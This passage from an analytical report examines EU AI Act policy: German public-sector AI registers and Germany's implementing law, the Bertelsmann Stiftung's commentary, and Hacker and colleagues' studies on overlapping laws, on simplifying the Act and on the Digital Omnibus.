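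Germany has a voluntary platform, the "Marketplace of AI Opportunities", which federal officials set up to help authorities find and share applications. In April 2025 it listed 48 systems in regular use, and Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues found many of the entries unintelligible. They recommend amending the constitution to replace it with a binding nationwide register, because the federal government has only limited power to impose rules on the authorities of the federal states, the Länder. Their second choice is a treaty between the federal government and the Länder.

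Objections to a register are older than the AI Act. In *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren*, a 2021 online debate on Meinungsbarometer.info, Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, said a register was not necessary for the time being and that the administrative burden should not grow. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, saw little point in a comprehensive register because a program that recommends books does little damage. Only Voss's objection applies to a register limited to the state's systems. The benefits office would already have most of the information from its impact assessments, but for a simple chatbot it would have to describe risks and countermeasures that it might not otherwise write down. A shorter form for such systems would address much of Voss's objection.

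Security is a reasonable concern if a register entry tells fraudsters how to avoid being flagged. But the city can say that its model uses income and household size without publishing the thresholds, and case-by-case exemptions can cover the remaining cases.

Whether the public would use a register is less clear. Weeke counts the entries in the Dutch registers but not their readers. A claimant waiting for a payment is unlikely to search a database, but a journalist or an advice centre that sees twenty similar cases might. A register could be useful with few readers, but somebody should measure how many it has before citing public trust as its main benefit.

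### Germany's implementing law

The dispute reached the Bundestag in March 2026, when its digital committee held a hearing on the government's draft law to implement the AI Act. In AlgorithmWatch's statement for the hearing, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, Sombetzki (2026) criticised the draft for not introducing a register and asked for one that would bind federal authorities and serve as a model for the Länder and municipalities. Binding only federal authorities avoids the constitutional problem but would leave out the city's benefits tool. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways, would run the register, and entries would also cover energy use and emissions.

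Sombetzki also objected to the draft's plan for supervising high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts. Under the plan, a chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents would supervise these systems, and the federal government makes the final decision on their appointment. Sombetzki preferred the data protection authorities, which are more independent. The choice of supervisor matters more because the public cannot read the police and migration entries in the EU database and has to rely on the supervisor.

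The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026. In a statement that day, *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the digital industry's association Bitkom welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur as the central body in a network of authorities. On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the Länder, let the law pass without calling for mediation. It appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It remains unconfirmed whether parliament added a register to the government's draft.

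### The foundation's commentary during the negotiations

Carla Hustedt, who led the Ethics of Algorithms project, took part in the same online debate as Voss and Krüger, which ran from November 2020 to January 2021, shortly before the Commission presented its proposal. In an interview that Meinungsbarometer.info dates to 17 November, she called for a legal duty to register all AI systems that state bodies use. Five months earlier, the foundation's input paper had asked for registration only of systems that may have a significant impact. Hustedt argued that the public often learned of such systems years after their introduction, according to the foundation's research. This delay supports the wider scope, because people cannot dispute an office's judgement that a system is insignificant if they do not know the system exists.

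Searches have found no feedback from the foundation on the Commission's April 2021 proposal, though it may have sent some. AlgorithmWatch filed a submission, according to its *Draft AI Act*. LobbyFacts lists a meeting about the AI Act between the foundation and a member of Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager's cabinet on 11 December 2023, days after negotiators reached a political agreement on the law.

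The foundation's public commentary in these years dealt largely with who gets a say. In a June 2023 post for reframe[Tech], Nicole Lemke and Asena Soydaş examined the German government's 2018 consultation on its AI strategy. They analysed 818 comments from 91 organisations and mapped which topics each type of organisation stressed. Forty-five of the participants were companies or business associations, and seven were public interest groups. The comments focused mostly on technology and the economy, and gave less attention to labour, civil rights, health and welfare. The figures do not show whose comments the government adopted, and they concern a national strategy rather than the AI Act.

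The post cites the Netherlands as a warning of what governments may overlook when they hear too few voices, but it confuses two cases. It attributes the false accusations against parents to SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud that a Dutch court stopped in 2020. The accusations came from a separate system at the tax authority, as Weeke's study correctly states.

Soydaş wrote about participation again in reframe[Tech]'s *Three facts about the Council of Europe's international negotiations* (2024), published that January. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, was then drafting a treaty on AI. Soydaş contrasted the treaty's focus on fundamental rights with the AI Act's treatment of AI as a product, and criticised the fact that civil society groups had been excluded from the drafting talks at the United States' request. The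 post also repeated those groups' warning that authoritarian governments could exploit an exception for national security. The treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 contains such an exception.

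## The studies on overlapping laws and on simplifying the AI Act

After the AI Act became law, the Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned two studies on whether companies and authorities could follow it alongside the rules that already bound them. Philipp Hacker wrote the first alone and the second with two co-authors.

### Where the Act meets other laws

*The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (Hacker, 2024) compares the Act with two digital laws and with the rules for finance, medicine and cars. The 48-page study appeared on 13 December 2024.

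The Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms to assess the risks they create for society. A platform that builds a chatbot into its service may have to assess much the same risks again under the AI Act. There is no clear guidance on when the GDPR allows a company to reuse personal data to train a generative model.

Banks face overlapping duties when they use AI to assess risk, and carmakers have to make driver-assistance systems comply with existing safety and liability law as well as the new requirements. In medicine, where approval bodies are already overstretched, Hacker found requirements that contradict each other. This could delay software that detects cancer or drafts medical reports.

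Overlapping rules are a milder problem than contradictory ones, because a company can still comply with them by doing some work twice. Most of the conflicts in reframe[Tech]'s summary of the study are overlaps or gaps in guidance, and only the entry on healthcare mentions contradictory requirements. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament. They consider each digital law well targeted on its own but find that together the laws create considerable complexity.

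Hacker suggested that in the short term the Commission could use implementing rules to let companies reuse work they have done under other laws, and national supervisors could issue guidelines for their sectors, as Heise's *AI regulation* reported. Neither step would change the Act itself. In the longer term, legislators in Brussels and the member states would have to remove the remaining contradictions and review the rules regularly.

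### A bank's credit model

If a German bank builds its own model to estimate whether loan applicants will repay, it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system and has the duties of both, from risk management to human oversight.

The bank already does much of this. The German supervisor's minimum requirements for risk management, known as MaRisk, contain a section on validating models. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation has rules for rating systems, and German equal treatment law restricts discrimination in lending.

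Under Article 17(4) of the AI Act, a bank that follows EU rules on internal governance meets most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, although it must still monitor the model after launch and report serious incidents. In his 2024 study, Hacker treats this provision as an example for other sectors. In the later study, he and his co-authors complain that the Act connects with banking law only on quality management. This is slightly overstated, since the Act also lets banks combine the risk management it requires with their existing procedures and keep the technical documentation and logs with their banking records.

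The online bank N26, interviewed for the second study, put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and the MaRisk section on models at about 90 percent. This is one interviewee's estimate, and it compares procedures more than purposes. Banking rules exist largely to keep banks solvent. A model that rejects reliable applicants from a poor district may still predict defaults well enough for the bank's risk managers, but the AI Act also requires the bank to check the data for bias. The same test report might serve both purposes, but someone has to verify this.

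Outside experts disagree on whether the rules conflict. *Unfit for purpose?* (Arnal 2025), a paper for the think tank CEPS, describes the requirements for credit scoring as overlapping and at times conflicting. The European Banking Authority compared the two regimes in November 2025 and found "no significant contradictions", according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes*. But *AI regulation in financial services*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the authority also noted that the Act gives banks no simplified way to meet its requirements on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity. In the authority's view, a bank can comply with both regimes but will do some of the work twice, a problem that guidelines could largely fix.

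### Fifteen interviews and a workshop

The second study appeared as a 17-page white paper on 30 October 2025 and as a 70-page full version on 25 November. For the full version, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews in September and October, most lasting between 38 and 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 stakeholders. They used purposive sampling, choosing participants for variety rather than at random. Participants included companies ranging from start-ups to SAP and BMW, as well as several civil society groups.

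Two researchers coded the transcripts inductively, drawing the categories from the interviews rather than from an existing theory. They labelled individual statements, grouped the labels into themes and combined the themes into broader categories.

Most interviewees liked the idea that duties should grow with risk, but companies struggled to tell which risk class their products belonged to. An industrial engineering firm was still waiting for the EU's promised examples of where high risk begins. Companies also complained of writing the same documentation for several laws. The forklift maker Jungheinrich said it would rather register a system than maintain "20 or 50 required documents". Civil society groups, by contrast, complained that the public would see very little of this documentation.

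Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on one's own data, caused particular confusion. BMW pointed out that if a company changes a model heavily enough, it takes on duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as explaining how the developer dealt with copyright in the training data.

A sample like this can reveal what kinds of problems exist, but not how many European companies have them, what compliance costs on average, or whether support for the Act is as broad as reported. The high-risk duties also did not yet apply, so the interviewees were describing their preparations and fears rather than experience of complying.

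The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study and opened its network to recruit participants for the interviews and workshop. Robert Kilian, one of the two authors responsible for the legal part, sat on the association's board. The study is therefore partly the work of an interested party, though this doesn't invalidate the findings, and the authors quote critics of their proposals at length. They also acknowledge that their proposals draw on their professional judgement and may diverge from the interviews, so "evidence-based" describes the first half of the study better than the second.

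The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act Can Be Simplified Without Losing Its Protective Effect* reports that the main obstacle is poor coordination with other laws, not the Act itself. The interviews do not fully support this. Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL criticised the Act directly, calling the high-risk category and its duties "neither understandable nor feasible to implement".

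### Moving rules into sectoral law

The most far-reaching proposal, from Hacker and colleagues, is to move all products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, in addition to each product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, legislators instead have to work the Act's requirements into the sector's law. Each sector moved to Section B would have until 2 August 2028 to add what its law lacks, chiefly rules on human oversight. A sector that missed the deadline would return to Section A.

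The fallback is essential, because without it a sector could put off the update forever. But it also means a manufacturer might not know until the last moment which regime to prepare for. Section B doesn't guarantee clarity either. BMW, whose cars already fall under it, asked whether legislators would copy the AI Act into vehicle approval rules or adapt it to cars.

Sectoral law has an advantage where the AI Act's general wording is too crude. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of "accuracy", but if one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is 99 percent accurate. Medical device law requires clinical evidence and benefits that outweigh the risks. The study proposes replacing "accuracy" with "performance", measured in whatever way suits the use.

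The authors would also shorten Annex III. Credit scoring and insurance would leave the list or, failing that, get a much wider version of the Article 17(4) shortcut. AI at work would get its own directive, which the EU would negotiate with employers and unions. The authors doubt that the AI Act's legal basis, which concerns the internal market, can support rules on workers' rights. However, in their summary table they propose removing employment from Annex III when the new directive is "initiated", not when it applies. Directives take years, and in the meantime software that ranks job applicants could lose its high-risk duties with nothing in their place.

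### Police footage and the duties of deployers

One proposal would make the Act stricter by extending its limits on live facial recognition to recorded footage. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with narrow exceptions for serious crimes. Searching recorded footage requires authorisation, but the offence need not be serious. A police force could therefore film a demonstration and identify the participants a few days later. The authors worry about countries that criminalise peaceful LGBTQ+ parades.

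By contrast, they would delete much of deployers' duty to monitor high-risk systems under Article 26, because tort law, which governs compensation for harm, already obliges people who use a dangerous product to monitor it. They cite a 2013 German ruling against Google over defamatory autocomplete suggestions, but concede that tort law has no public enforcement. The Google case required a victim who noticed the harm and went to court, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows enough to sue.

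The authors also find it hard to justify requiring private lenders and certain insurers, but not private employers, to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. They want the duty to cover either all private deployers of high-risk systems or none, but do not say which they prefer.

### Fine-tuning, training and standards

Suppose a small company fine-tunes a large model to sort job applications, and the resulting system disadvantages women. The company is responsible for the finished system, but the bias may come from the original model. At present the model's developer only has to sign an agreement on what information it will supply. Authorities can impose a penalty if there is no agreement, but not if the agreement is unhelpful.

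The paper calls for an enforceable duty to cooperate that would give the small company the right to run the same inputs through the original model and compare the results. Developers could choose to deposit a reference copy. If they did not, and a modified version caused harm, courts would presume the original was defective until the developer showed otherwise.

The Act would also have to define when fine-tuning creates a new model, with full duties for whoever changed it. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. The study recommends writing this threshold into the Act, because guidelines do not bind courts. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, since a little training on biased data can do a lot of damage, so the study recommends an additional risk check below the threshold.

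Article 4 requires AI literacy of staff who work with AI. The authors propose exempting people who cannot influence a system's results, such as supermarket employees at an automated checkout. About 35 technical standards are in preparation, and a single standard usually costs between €100 and €300. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards of this kind must be freely accessible, but two international standards bodies have gone to court to protect their copyright. The authors want free access and public money so that small companies and civil society groups can help write the standards. Large firms, many of them American, currently dominate that work.

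### The dispute over delay

At the time of the interviews, the original deadline of August 2026 was less than a year away, and companies estimated that they needed at least 12 months to implement a single standard. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what the law requires, often with expensive lawyers, and it is not presumed to comply. When asked what it most wanted to change, one large company said it wanted more time.

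Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, objected that companies had helped cause the delays and were now using them to reopen the debate. He argued that a postponement would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He also expected authorities to be short-staffed and lenient at first, so companies would get a grace period anyway. The only additional effect of a formal delay, in his view, would be to prevent authorities from pursuing even deliberate and serious violations.

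Michael Kolain of the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie saw the demand as a tactic of the large technology companies. If there had to be relief, Kolain preferred two years of gentler enforcement for small and medium-sized firms.

The authors sided mostly with the companies. They proposed applying the rules from August 2027 and starting enforcement a year later or, alternatively, temporarily pausing enforcement for smaller firms. That alternative is hard to reconcile with their argument against a general exemption for such firms. They argued that a bad hiring tool discriminates just as much when a small company makes it.

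The companies' practical complaint was justified, because a standard that arrives after the deadline can't help them meet it. Bering's point about deliberate violations is just as strong. A rule that spared companies making an honest effort while letting authorities pursue the worst cases would have addressed both concerns, but neither the authors' proposal nor the eventual law included one.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

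The full study came out six days after the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, but its policy chapter still describes the package as forthcoming. The chapter therefore doesn't address the Commission's text, and similarities between the two are not evidence of influence. The table compares the main proposals with the Commission's draft and with the law after the 2026 amendment.

| Subject | Hacker and colleagues | Commission's draft, November 2025 | Law in December 2026 |
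|---|---|---|---|
| Products in Annex I, Section A | Move all to Section B | No general move | Only machinery moved |
| Credit scoring and employment | Remove from Annex III, employment after work on a new directive begins | Both stay | Both stay |
| Facial recognition in recorded footage | Ban with narrow exceptions | No ban | No ban |
| Sensitive data for bias tests | Allow for all AI systems | Allow for all AI systems and models | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
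| High-risk rules | Apply from August 2027, enforce from August 2028 | Start once standards and other support are ready, by December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) at the latest | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content | Bring forward to February 2026 | Existing systems exempt until February 2027 | Existing systems exempt until December 2026 |

The Commission's draft went further on AI literacy than the authors did. It would have replaced the companies' duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage training.

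The legislators gave companies the time they had asked for but adopted little of the structural reform. Fixed dates are at least easier to plan for than the Commission's moving deadline. In June 2026 the European Parliament presented the changes as helping companies while preserving the Act's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed them as more cosmetic than real and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo considers the Act too demanding and Bering criticises it from the opposite side, but both doubt that postponement settles anything.

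### The foundation's own line

Asena Soydaş, who managed the study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, wrote in its preface that simplification must not become a political measure that weakens trust and institutions. In her view, it should give start-ups and smaller firms clear, workable rules while preserving fundamental rights and the core of the EU's digital law. She repeats the authors' view that simplification does not mean deregulation, but does not endorse the individual reforms they propose.

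Some of those reforms meet the foundation's test more easily than others. The limits on facial recognition and the duty to cooperate on fine-tuned models would strengthen protection. Moving product rules into sectoral laws could preserve it if those laws are brought up to the same standard. Deleting monitoring duties and relying on tort law seems very likely to weaken protection, because the people least able to sue would lose the benefit of public supervision.

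The foundation has also turned increasingly to infrastructure. In 2025 it published *EuroStack*, a report by Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone. *EuroStack* calls for European alternatives at every level from chips to AI, partly through public procurement that favours European suppliers. The foundation published a brief on European public AI in 2026. These plans are relevant to regulation because some of the Act's difficulties stem from dependence on a few large developers. For example, a small firm that fine-tunes an American model may struggle to get the information it needs. A publicly funded model could come with full documentation from the start, although the firm would still have to meet the high-risk requirements if it used that model to rank job applicants.
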